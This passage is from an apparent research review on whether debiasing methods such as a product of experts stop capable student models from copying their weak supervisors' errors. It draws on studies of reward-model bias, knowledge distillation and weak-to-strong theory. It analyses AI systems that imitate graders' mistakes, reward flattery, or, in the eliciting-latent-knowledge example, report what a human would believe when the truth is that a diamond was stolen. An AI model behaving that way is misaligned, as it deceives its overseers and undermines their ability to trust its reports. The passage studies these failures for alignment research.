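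Suppose the researcher gives more weight to images with misleading backgrounds, until the background matches the label only half the time. The background no longer helps reduce the loss, and the average gradient stays at 0.5 until the student learns another feature that does. The object still matches the label on 95% of images, including 95% of those with extra weight. After the same number of training steps, the student will probably rely on the object more than it would have without the extra weight.

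A product of experts should cause less of this. The frozen bias-only model supplies the background's contribution from the start, so an undecided student gets gradients of 0.05 and 0.95, the same as an ordinary student that has already learned the background. If training reached the optimum, the student would give the object the same weight with or without the product, because the product subtracts only what the bias-only model predicts.

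But errors from a cue can become more common even if its weight stays the same. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, studies a different remedy, which is to edit training images so that a cue such as the background becomes random. Alavi proves that, in a simple logistic model with independent cues, making one cue random leaves the weights of the others unchanged. But the removed cue no longer helps offset the others when they point to the wrong answer, so accuracy falls on some groups of examples, though never on the worst-performing one. Length likewise stopped offsetting a misleading tone in the earlier worked example.

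The UrbanCars results fit this explanation well. Without debiasing, the model lost 11.3 points when only the object was misleading and 68.5 when the background was misleading too. After DI training with background labels, these losses were 27.0 and 25.2 points, so the background hardly mattered any more, either in offsetting a misleading object or in adding to the loss. In all eight runs with one set of labels, the loss with both cues misleading shrank.

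Whether debiasing helps overall therefore depends on how often each combination occurs. In data like the UrbanCars training set, images where only the object misleads are 19 times as common as images where both cues mislead. DI training with background labels lowered accuracy on such data from 97.8% to 94.7%.

Alavi also tested how far removal carries over to cues that the edits did not change. A network learned to tell cats from dogs in images with eight artificial cues, such as a coloured border, and the edits made four of them random. On groups of images where only the other four cues were misleading, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on average. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups and rose significantly in none.

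That is close to a worst case, because the cues were independent by design and the network, trained from scratch, was poor at recognising the animals themselves. In a second experiment, Alavi fine-tuned a pretrained network on photographs of birds with two cues, the background and a watermark. Making the background random lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Making the watermark random lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. When both were random, accuracy was at least 98.2% in every group.

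On ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, Li and colleagues found smaller and more mixed effects:

- **Little change elsewhere.** Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark, so models learn to associate watermarks with cartons. Adding watermarks to training images at random cut the accuracy lost on watermarked test images from 25.4 points to 5.8. The losses on tests of texture and background hardly changed.
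- **Some carry-over.** Replacing backgrounds reduced the loss on the background test from 5.2 points to 4.7. On one test of reliance on texture, the loss also fell, from 56.2 points to 54.5.
- **Possible growth.** Changing the texture of training images reduced reliance on texture, but a watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference amounts to three photographs.

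### Biases that remain in the representation

These experiments all measure a model's answers, but a model can stop using a cue in its answers and still encode it internally. Mendelson and Belinkov tested for this by freezing each trained model and fitting a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, to its internal representations of sentence pairs. The probe was trained to predict whether a pair had a biased feature, for example whether every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. They also calculated a compression score, which is higher when the probe can extract the feature more easily.

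Debiasing usually made the feature easier to extract. For word overlap on MNLI, the score was 1.9 for BERT before fine-tuning and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. With a product of experts, it was between 3.6 and 4.2, depending on the bias-only model and on whether the two models trained together. Mendelson and Belinkov also found that, in six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, the debiasing methods that improved the model's answers most tended to leave the bias easier to extract.

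Each of those correlations covers only six to eight models, and the increases from the product of experts were sometimes tiny. For negation words in FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, ordinary fine-tuning gave 2.97 and the product of experts gave between 3.00 and 3.12. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports from similar measurements that every debiasing method except its own made several biases easier to extract from models trained on MNLI.

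The algebra helps explain why bias can become easier to extract from the student. The product changes what the student should output but doesn't push it to discard information. To treat high-overlap pairs more cautiously, the student first has to recognise them. Mendelson and Belinkov say that easier extraction is not necessarily bad.

Suppose a developer uses a bias-only model to keep a student from learning its supervisor's preference for long answers, then fine-tunes the student on more of that supervisor's labels without the bias-only model. The preference could return quickly, because the student already represents length in an easily usable form. This is an inference from the probes, which do not measure how fast a bias comes back.

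### Reward models and human preferences

MNLI and UrbanCars have correct labels, whereas Shen and colleagues worked with human preferences. They tested how much their product of experts reduced length bias by measuring the rank correlation between reward and reply length on held-out data, for reward models built on three language models. The correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.24 with BLOOMZ, from 0.26 to 0.24 with LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.14 with Alpaca.

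Most of the correlation remained in every case, though some of it may be legitimate. Shen and colleagues say their method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

The effect on a chatbot was clearer. On one dataset, reinforcement learning made the Alpaca-based chatbot's replies 34% longer with the ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the debiased one. In a human comparison that counted ties as half a win, the chatbot trained with the debiased reward model won 57% of the time. These results concern length and overall quality, so they don't show what happened to the annotators' other biases.

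*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets biases involving the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text, as well as length. A bias-only model that captured length would probably also capture some of the preference for many paragraphs, since longer replies tend to have more of them, but it would capture little of any bias involving exclamation marks.

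A length model is even less able to represent flattery. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests whether a reward model resists flattering wrong answers. A standard reward model was vulnerable to them, especially when more of its training data contained the bias. The paper left Shen and colleagues' product of experts out of the comparison, on the grounds that it was designed mainly for length, so the test did not measure that method's effect on flattery.

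In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available, for several biases. In one test, each model chose between a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct one, which was either concise or padded to almost three times the length. The oldest model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Curation is not a product of experts, but the result resembles the over-correction that an overconfident bias-only model can cause.

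Correcting for length did not remove the other biases. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer contained such a phrase, their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and uncertainty by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activations. This worked less well for flattery, which they think is a more complex feature that depends on context.

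In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, strengthening a length penalty shortened a chatbot's average reply from 204 to 170 tokens. Its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. They attribute this to the penalty discouraging hedging, which takes extra words and which reward models already score lower.

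Its tendency to give in to users, by contrast, did not change significantly. A penalty on length could have encouraged flattery as well, because in a separate analysis of 14,375 replies from eight models to people describing a personal conflict, replies that sided with the person were on average about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. Twelve showed that the final model had improved but did not track enough of its other biases to rule out that one had grown. None of the 30 measured the final model's confidence, the trait that increased in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

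## The case that more capable students learn the remaining errors

The studies of MNLI, UrbanCars and reward models show that biases can survive debiasing, but not whether a more capable student learns more of them. The argument that it does is that the labels are the supervisor's judgments, errors included, so a student that predicts those judgments fits the labels better than one that answers correctly. A more capable student should be better at predicting them.

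### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, develops this argument with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. For each plan it might carry out, the AI predicts what a security camera will show. Its developers also want to ask it questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They therefore train an extra part of the network, the *reporter*, on the answers people give after watching the camera's videos.

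Two kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A *direct translator* reports where the AI expects the diamond to be. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a fake image of it, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

If people answer every training question correctly, the two reporters fit the labels equally well, and training could produce either. If even one label is wrong, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues set labelling mistakes aside for most of their report because they think the problem is hard enough without them, but weak supervision involves such mistakes from the start.

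Greater capability could also make simulation the simpler solution. The direct translator has to convert the AI's concepts into human ones, which gets harder as the AI's model of the world grows more detailed. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. In their example, the AI tracks single cells, while people track "objects" made of many cells. The translator must store the full pattern of cells for every object, so it grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator needs only people's rules of thumb about how objects move and collide, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, training that selects for simple solutions will produce the simulator. An AI that predicts a world with people in it also needs a good model of people, which the reporter could reuse.

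Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible situation in which a training method fails, without estimating how likely that situation is. They also leave open that honesty may have an advantage, because the direct translator can reuse conclusions the AI has already reached, while the simulator has to reason through the human's view separately. A penalty on computation might therefore favour the translator, at least on questions that are hard for a human to reason about.

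### Simulation after debiasing

With a bias-only model, a student gains less by simulating the supervisor. The table shows how much less in the earlier worked example, where the bias-only model captures length (A) but not a confident tone (B). It lists the average training loss, in nats, for a student that uses only the truth and for one that predicts the supervisor as well as possible.

| Training | Student that uses only the truth | Student that simulates the supervisor |
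|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Product with a length-only model | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The bias-only model supplies the effect of length, which lowers the truthful student's loss. The simulator's loss stays the same because it just leaves length out of its own output. The simulator's advantage therefore falls from 0.25 to 0.10, so about two-fifths of the incentive to simulate the supervisor remains, all of it due to tone.

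This calculation assumes that the student can separate tone from length. A student that learned about people during pretraining may instead have a single ready-made feature for "what this grader would say", with both biases inside it. Suppose the student can combine only this feature and the truth. It then has to take length and tone together or leave both, and the lowest loss comes from a compromise:

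$$m = 1.42T + 0.78A + 0.78B$$

More than half of the original length bias (1.39) returns, although the bias-only model captured it perfectly. The two cues add up to 1.56 and outweigh the truth whenever both contradict it, so the student scores 81%, the same as under ordinary training. A student flexible enough to represent length separately would subtract it with further training. The example is a calculation, and no experiment has shown that real students bundle biases this way.

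Penalizing simulation directly runs into a similar difficulty. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. A human simulator can satisfy this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. It picks one of the possible worlds that fit what the person can see, and answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary as much as required, but they are no more honest. A length-only model has the same weakness, because it removes the incentive for one symptom of imitation but leaves the incentive to imitate without that symptom.

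### A very strong student with unlimited labels

The argument is clearest for a student with enough data and flexibility to minimize its expected cross-entropy. Any student's expected cross-entropy equals the unpredictability of the supervisor's verdicts plus a penalty for every difference between the student's probabilities and the supervisor's. Only exact imitation makes that penalty zero. Burns and colleagues accept that in their own setup, simply fitting the weak labels with infinite training data should produce a perfect imitator and a PGR of zero.

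With a product of experts, a student that reaches this limit has still learned every uncaptured error, including subtle ones that a less capable student would have missed. These errors do harm only where they outweigh the student's evidence for the truth. On this view, each gain in capability lets the student learn more of the supervisor's uncaptured errors.

The limit may be a long way off, because a student may need to be much stronger than its supervisor to imitate it exactly. A student can know every rule its supervisor uses and still be unable to reproduce the way the supervisor mixes them. Suppose a grader sometimes rewards detail and sometimes rewards brevity, more or less at random. If the student considers only those two rules, each one contradicts about half of the relevant verdicts. To match the grader, the student needs a third hypothesis that describes the wavering itself, and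 a model only slightly stronger than the grader may not have one. It may instead treat the wavering as noise and fall back on what it knows about good answers.

So copying need not rise steadily with capability. It could fall while students are moderately stronger than their supervisors and rise once they are strong enough to model the supervisor in detail. This is compatible with the 2023 finding that larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors, which the opposing view relies on. But it also makes the argument hard to refute, because the limit doesn't determine how large a capability gap or how many labels it takes for copying to rise again.

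### Overfitting to weak labels

Students in the 2023 experiments learned some of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues tracked reward models' accuracy on true labels during training. Accuracy usually kept improving when the gap between student and supervisor was small, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning something general about the supervisor's errors rather than memorising individual wrong labels.

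To measure the harm, Burns and colleagues checked each student against the true labels and recorded its highest accuracy during training. A developer with only weak supervision couldn't do this, because they wouldn't have the true labels. Stopping at that peak raised PGR by about 5 percentage points for reward models and about 15 on language tasks, compared with training to the end. On language tasks, it was still about 10 points better than stopping when the student agreed most with held-out weak labels. Picking the peak from noisy measurements slightly exaggerates all of these gains.

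The link between error learning and the size of the student-supervisor gap supports the view that more capable students learn more errors, but either a larger student or a weaker supervisor can widen the gap. A weaker supervisor also makes more errors for the student to learn, so the pattern can't be attributed to the student's capability alone.

Agreement between student and supervisor also suggests copying. Across all task types and model sizes, students trained with ordinary fine-tuning agreed with their supervisors often, and in many cases noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. A student can agree more often than that only if the supervisor mistakes it repeats outnumber the mistakes it makes on questions the supervisor got right.

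Results on chess puzzles, where the task was to find the best first move, are more direct evidence about larger students. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, and with the weakest supervisors it was close to zero. Accuracy levelled off and may even have declined for the largest students. On language tasks, by contrast, larger students recovered more of the gap. A falling PGR is also weaker evidence than falling accuracy, because a larger student has a higher ceiling, so its PGR is lower even if its accuracy stays the same.

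### Errors that are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues suspected that their students did well partly because one language model's mistakes are hard for another to reproduce. They tested this by building supervisors that a student could imitate perfectly.

They took the internal features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes for a set of science questions. The supervisor was a linear classifier that could use only the first part of the feature list, trained on 10,000 true labels. It then labelled another 13,000 questions for a student that could use every feature, including all of the supervisor's. They compared three kinds of weak label:

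- **The supervisor's own verdicts.** The student barely improved on the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right.
- **True labels with random flips.** These labels were exactly as accurate as the supervisor's verdicts, but the student did much better than the labels it learned from.
- **Verdicts with random flips added.** Here the verdicts came from a supervisor with 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

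In the third result, the student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, even though its extra features would have allowed it to do better. Its agreement with the supervisor never reached 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

These students were linear classifiers on fixed features, so unlike a fine-tuned language model, they had no stronger prior belief about the right answer. The next experiment used fine-tuned language models and made imitation as easy as possible. The researchers added to each question a sentence in which the speaker gives the weak label as an opinion and asks what the model thinks, so the student only had to repeat that opinion to match its training labels.

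Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Burns and colleagues also tried adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. This term had raised PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but with the opinion in the prompt, PGR reached only 0.046, with large variation between tasks. Evidently, being able to answer correctly was not enough to stop these students from copying when copying was trivial.

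The setup is deliberately extreme, and no real grader's verdict appears in the question. It represents a student that can work out the verdict for itself. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they train on so much human writing. The students in their experiments had never trained to predict small language models, so Burns and colleagues warn that their results may look better than those for future models under human supervision.

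A second difference also suggests that more capable students may learn the remaining errors. People had probably discussed many of the test questions, or similar ones, in the students' pretraining text, which made the right answers easier to elicit. On questions where a future model knows more than any person, the correct answer may not appear in its training data, but human reactions to such questions will be common there.

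### Errors that student and supervisor share

A student and its supervisor may both get a hard question wrong independently, so counting shared mistakes can exaggerate how much the student copied. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, offer a way to separate copied errors from independent ones. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 study. They also trained each student on true labels to find out which questions it could answer when supervised correctly.

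The weakly supervised student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the properly supervised student got right. It got the other 28.1% wrong, although the same model could have learned to answer them. If all of the tasks had two possible answers, as in the 2023 study, each of these mistakes repeated the supervisor's. Some of the mistakes may be due to chance, since two training runs of one model never agree completely. But Goel and colleagues used the loss term that rewards confidence, which is meant to reduce copying, so ordinary training might have produced more of these errors.

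The students also learned things from their supervisors that true labels had not taught them. On questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 42.2% of the time. Students apparently pick up some of the supervisor's particular judgments, good and bad, not just a general idea of the task. Goel and colleagues add that students relied more on their own earlier beliefs when answering new questions than when answering questions they had trained on.

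They also measured how alike the two models were before weak-to-strong training. Simple agreement would mislead here, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracies:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

A value of 0 means the models are as alike as two independent models with the same accuracies, and 1 means they agree completely. The more alike supervisor and student were, the less the student gained from training (a correlation of −0.85). Part of this reflects the difference in their accuracy, and controlling for that difference weakened the correlation to −0.35. A low gain doesn't show that the student copied more errors, because the gain is measured from the student's own starting accuracy and a similar supervisor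 may only have had little to teach.

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The questions that strong models still get wrong are harder, but this seemed to explain little of the trend.

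If this trend continues, a capable student will share many errors with a capable AI supervisor before training starts. The student's own knowledge then can't correct those errors, and every label confirms them. A bias-only model that misses these errors won't stop the labels from confirming them. However, the trend only compares models of similar capability, while in weak supervision the student and supervisor differ in capability. Their errors could become less alike as that gap widens.

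Students can also be confidently wrong where the supervisor was unsure. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked at the errors a student made when choosing between two chatbot replies. They measured how often, among those errors, the student gave the worse reply a probability above 75% while the supervisor gave it between 25% and 75%. They call this "blind-spot deception", though the measure doesn't involve intent to deceive. Across four training methods and two datasets, the share was usually below 8% but reached 16% in one case and 46% in another.

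Labels that record only which reply a supervisor chose omit how unsure it was. If it prefers the worse reply by 55% to 45%, a student trained on those labels may learn that preference as a firm rule. The study doesn't show that this happened, because it counts the student's confident errors regardless of which reply the supervisor preferred. It also excludes errors that both models make confidently, which are the clearest candidates for copying.

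The best predictor of these errors was how widely the student's confidence varied, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over the eight combinations. The correlation is partly arithmetic. In the combination with the narrowest spread, the standard deviation was about 0.12, so the student's confidence would have to fall two standard deviations below an even split to count as confidently wrong. Osooli and colleagues call the result exploratory, and they tested only Llama models. They did not vary the student's size to test whether more capable students make more of these errors.

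### Whether larger models simulate people better

The warning about future models depends on their ability to predict human judgments. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) measures a version of this ability with 20 datasets of human answers, including responses to opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and general-knowledge questions. A model predicts what share of a group chose each option. It scores 100 for an exact match and 0 for doing no better than guessing that all options are equally popular.

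Among 45 models with up to 405 billion parameters, the larger models in each family generally scored higher on SimBench, and multiplying size by a given factor added a roughly constant number of points. Scores also rose with general knowledge and reasoning. Across eight models, SimBench scores had a 0.94 correlation with scores on a hard academic test. These results support a premise of the argument, that more capable models predict people better.

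The best score, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was still only 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. These models date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.5, when it could reason at length before answering. Hu and colleagues suggest that careful deliberation is a poor match for the quick rules of thumb behind many human answers.

For supervisor errors, results on particular kinds of question matter more than the average result. Models predicted stated opinions better than choices, such as which of two gambles people prefer. Even the best models often scored below zero on conspiracy beliefs, where many human answers are likely to be mistaken. Hu and colleagues also cite earlier work that found simulated people are too rational and make too few human-like errors. A model could therefore become much better at predicting people's answers in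 general while remaining poor at predicting their mistakes.

Other results suggest that systematic errors may be among the easier ones to predict. Training models to follow instructions improved their scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but lowered them where people are most divided. A bias that most graders share makes them agree, even when the answer is wrong. Fine-tuning a Llama model on human choices from psychology experiments, which produced Centaur, also improved its predictions of the SimBench answers, but less than ordinary instruction training did.

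SimBench measures whether a model can predict people's responses when asked to. A student fine-tuned on a grader's labels isn't asked to predict the grader, and it might answer from its own knowledge even if it could simulate the grader. The benchmark supports the claim that more capable students will be able to copy human errors, but it doesn't test whether training leads them to do so.

### The missing bias-only model

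One objection is that none of these experiments trained a student alongside a bias-only model. This is only a partial objection because, as the algebra shows, the product of experts does not discourage a student from learning errors that the bias-only model misses. In the experiment with science questions, a bias-only model with 100 of the supervisor's 300 features would still leave the student to learn most of what the other 200 contribute to the supervisor's verdicts.

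But the experiments don't show how much of the copying came from errors that a bias-only model would have captured. For instance, students in the 2023 study learned errors placed on the longest inputs especially fast, and a length-only model could have captured most of those errors. The errors that students learn most readily may often be the easiest to capture. If so, debiasing would remove much of the overfitting that Burns and colleagues observed, and the remaining errors would be harder to learn than their results suggest.

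The experiment with the opinion in the prompt is the extreme case. A bias-only model that read only the added sentence would predict every weak label, so the student would copy nothing from that sentence but, as the formula for the optimum implies, would also learn nothing about the task. With a real supervisor, the student has to learn the task from the same labels that contain the errors, and a more capable student can learn more about the task and more of the errors from them.

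## The case that more capable students resist the remaining errors

Copying the supervisor's mistakes would lower a student's training loss, but training does not always reach the lowest possible loss. Pretraining already gives a capable student much of the information it needs to tell which answers are right. Fine-tuning mainly has to get the student to use that information on the task, and flawed labels may be enough for that. The supervisor's mistakes come from limits that the student doesn't share, so the student has to learn them from the labels alone. As students improve, the right answers become easier to learn, while the mistakes may stay as hard as before.

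Debiasing could strengthen this argument if a bias-only model captures the errors that are easiest to learn, because a student may then finish training before it learns the remaining errors.

### Error agreement falls with student size

The main evidence is that Burns and colleagues found, to their surprise, that larger students consistently had lower error agreement than smaller ones, meaning they repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. This happened even though all the students were trained to match the supervisor's labels, without early stopping, and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. The pattern appeared on language tasks and in reward models, and it held when the researchers used cross-entropy instead of counting matching answers.

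They suggest that pretrained models have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited.

Error agreement is an ambiguous measure of copying, though. With two possible answers, a student that rejects a wrong answer must be right, so a student that knows more will have lower error agreement even if the weak labels lower its accuracy just as much. Suppose weak labels lower every student's accuracy by 20 points on the questions the supervisor gets wrong. A small student that could have answered 60% of them correctly drops to 40%, so its error agreement is 60%. A large student that could have answered 90% correctly drops to 70%, so its error agreement is only 30%.

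Separating the two effects requires also training each student on true labels. Goel and colleagues did this, but their students were all about the same size.

Results from the loss term that rewards students for confidence in their own answers are further evidence that a student's knowledge matters. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but for smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Reinforcing a student's beliefs should help only if they are better than the supervisor's labels. The term reduced agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful settings, students matched the true answers more often than they matched their supervisor.

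Burns and colleagues also examined how weak labels change a student's internal features. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained with true labels on the original features averaged 72% accuracy, and full fine-tuning on true labels averaged 82%. After the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, noticeably better than the student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the student's features, even though some of the supervisor's errors still appeared in its answers.

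### Open models and distillation

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) to supervise Llama 3 (8 billion). The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The team used early stopping and, by default, the confidence term. The replication confirms that students can outperform their supervisors, but it used only one student, so it doesn't test whether error agreement falls with student size.

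EleutherAI also tried to make the student rely more on its existing knowledge. Retraining fresh copies of the student on its own improved labels did not consistently help. Discarding the labels that conflicted most with a probe of the student's features made results worse than ordinary training. The team suggests ordinary training may already elicit nearly all of this student's knowledge about these tasks.

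More evidence comes from *knowledge distillation*, which trains a student to copy another model's predictions, usually to compress a large model into a small one. Failures to copy are informative here because copying is the goal. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to match a teacher with the same architecture. The student had enough capacity to copy the teacher exactly, since it could have had the same parameters, but its agreement with the teacher on test images stayed far below 99%. When the teacher was a group of networks, giving the student more capacity made very little difference. They attribute much of the failure to optimization, because students did not fully match the teacher even on the training images.

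Students that copied their teacher less closely were sometimes more accurate. When student and teacher had the same architecture, adding artificial images to the training set raised the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy. When the teacher was a more accurate group of three networks, higher agreement came with slightly higher accuracy. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a student's performance and how closely its responses matched the teacher's.

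In one of Stanton and colleagues' experiments, however, the student did learn most of its teacher's errors. They trained a small network on just 200 handwritten digits, to about 85% accuracy, and had it label a very large set of images for an identical student. With enough of these images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test digits, so it must have repeated over nine in ten of the teacher's mistakes. The student had no pretraining, and therefore no prior knowledge of digits that could contradict the labels.

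### Errors the student cannot represent

A student can also avoid an error because it cannot represent that error. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) calculate how much this helps students that predict a number, such as a score, and minimize squared error. In the simplest case, the student's pretrained features are fixed and fine-tuning adjusts only a final linear layer. Training then finds the function closest to the supervisor's labels among those the student can represent, which is called a *projection*.

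Let $f$ be the truth and let the supervisor's labels be $g = f + e$, where $e$ is its error. Write $P$ for the projection. If the student can represent the truth exactly, then $Pf = f$, and the student learns

$$Pg = f + Pe$$

The student's error is therefore $Pe$, the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. The rest, $e - Pe$, is at right angles to everything the student can represent, so Pythagoras' theorem applies:

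$$\|e\|^2 = \|Pe\|^2 + \|e - Pe\|^2$$

Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the average squared value over all inputs. The left side is the supervisor's error, and Li and Cai call the two terms on the right its *transmitted* and *filtered* parts. The transmitted part is the student's error, and the filtered part is how much lower that error is than the supervisor's.

It is also the student's final training loss, because $g - Pg = e - Pe$. Charikar and colleagues call this loss the *misfit*, and their theorem means that the student's gain over the supervisor equals the misfit. If the student's functions form a convex set instead of a full linear space, the gain is at least as large as the misfit. In their experiments on artificial and real data, the gain and the misfit matched closely.

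As an invented example, suppose each answer has a quality $u$ and a length $v$, which are independent and each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The correct score is $3u$, but the supervisor gives $2u + 2v$, so it undervalues quality and rewards length. Its error is $-u + 2v$, and its mean squared error is $1 + 4 = 5$.

A student that can represent only quality learns $2u$. It undervalues quality as the supervisor does, which leaves an error of 1, but it filters out the length bias, which gives a gain of 4. If the student can also represent length, it can fit the supervisor's scores perfectly. Its misfit then falls to 0, its error rises to 5, and the gain disappears.

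Adding features can only move error from the filtered part to the transmitted part, so a larger function space never helps and often hurts when the student can already represent the truth. In this setting, a bias-only model that supplied the length term, $2v$, would return the larger student's error to 1. Errors that the bias-only model missed would still reach the student if it could represent them.

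Li and Cai extend the analysis to students that can represent only part of the truth. Such a student makes some error even with perfect labels, so its total error is

$$\|f - Pf\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2$$

This explains their example, in which supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 produce students with errors of 3 and 6. The same numbers arise in the grading example if long answers deserve a slightly higher score, so the true score is $3u + 1.41v$. A student that sees only quality then has an error of 2 even when trained on true labels. The table shows how the outcome depends on where the supervisor goes wrong.

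| Supervisor's misjudgment | Supervisor's error | Error of student that sees only quality | Error of student that sees both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality by 1, length by 2 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 5 |
| Quality by 2, length by 1 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 |

Enlarging the student's function space raises its error in the top row and lowers it in the bottom row. In general, adding a feature that is uncorrelated with the existing ones helps if the truth depends on it more strongly than the supervisor's error does. Otherwise, the student loses more by copying the error than it gains by learning that part of the truth.

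### Limited data, penalties and early stopping

A student may also fail to learn errors that it could represent. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* isolates the effect of limited data by using the same linear model for supervisor and student and training both to convergence without penalties. If the student gets at least as many weak labels as it has parameters, it reproduces the supervisor exactly. With fewer labels, many solutions fit, and training converges to the one with the smallest weights. That solution keeps only some of what the supervisor learned, mostly what depends on the features that vary most. The student improves on the supervisor if this discards more of the supervisor's error than of the truth.

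In one simulation with 400 parameters, the student was worse than its supervisor with fewer than about 17 labels and better with more. The gain has to disappear at 400 labels, because the student then becomes an exact copy of the supervisor.

In the paper's second model, the student can have more features than the supervisor, and whichever is scarcer, labels or features, filters the supervisor's errors. In one simulation with a 64-feature supervisor, 400-dimensional inputs, and 900 weak labels, the student began to outperform the supervisor at about 118 features, but with more than 400 features it would copy the supervisor exactly. But when labels are scarcer than features, and there are enough labels to learn the truth, adding features can only help once the student has enough of them.

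Large language models resemble this second situation because they have far more parameters than a typical fine-tuning set has labels. The analogy is loose, since the theory covers linear models with random features. The paper also cites language-model experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's gain, even when the student had much more capacity than its teacher.

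Regularization, a training penalty on complicated fits, can have a similar effect. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes a supervisor and student that use the same features, each with a penalty on large weights. If the supervisor's penalty is ideal or too strong, the student can never outperform the supervisor. If it is too weak, the supervisor has fitted noise in its own training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove some of that noise. The student doesn't need to be more capable for this to work. However, the penalty would not necessarily remove a consistent error, such as a preference for long answers, because that isn't noise.

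Early stopping works because gradient descent learns some patterns sooner than others. In a linear model with independent features, by time $t$ the student has learned a fraction $1 - e^{-st}$ of a feature's final weight, where $s$ is the feature's variance. Suppose the truth depends on a feature with variance 1 and the supervisor's error on a feature with variance 0.1. At time 3, the student has learned 95% of the truth and 26% of the error. By time 50, it has learned over 99% of both. If the variances were swapped, stopping at time 3 would leave the student with 95% of the error and only 26% of the truth.

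*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies early stopping in a student that can represent more than its supervisor. Each artificial example contains easy clues, hard clues or both, along with noise. The supervisor, a linear network, can learn only the easy clues, so it guesses when an example has only hard ones. The student, a nonlinear network, can learn both kinds. When an example contains both, the easy clue lets the supervisor label it correctly, and the student can use that label to learn the hard clue.

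Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant data, a student stopped at the right time gives the true answer for every training example, including the mislabelled ones. In one simulation, a student trained on 20,000 labels from a supervisor that was 85.1% accurate became almost perfect early on. It then fitted the wrong labels, and its accuracy fell. In such runs, the student often ended up at about the supervisor's level or slightly below. They observed this decline but did not prove it.

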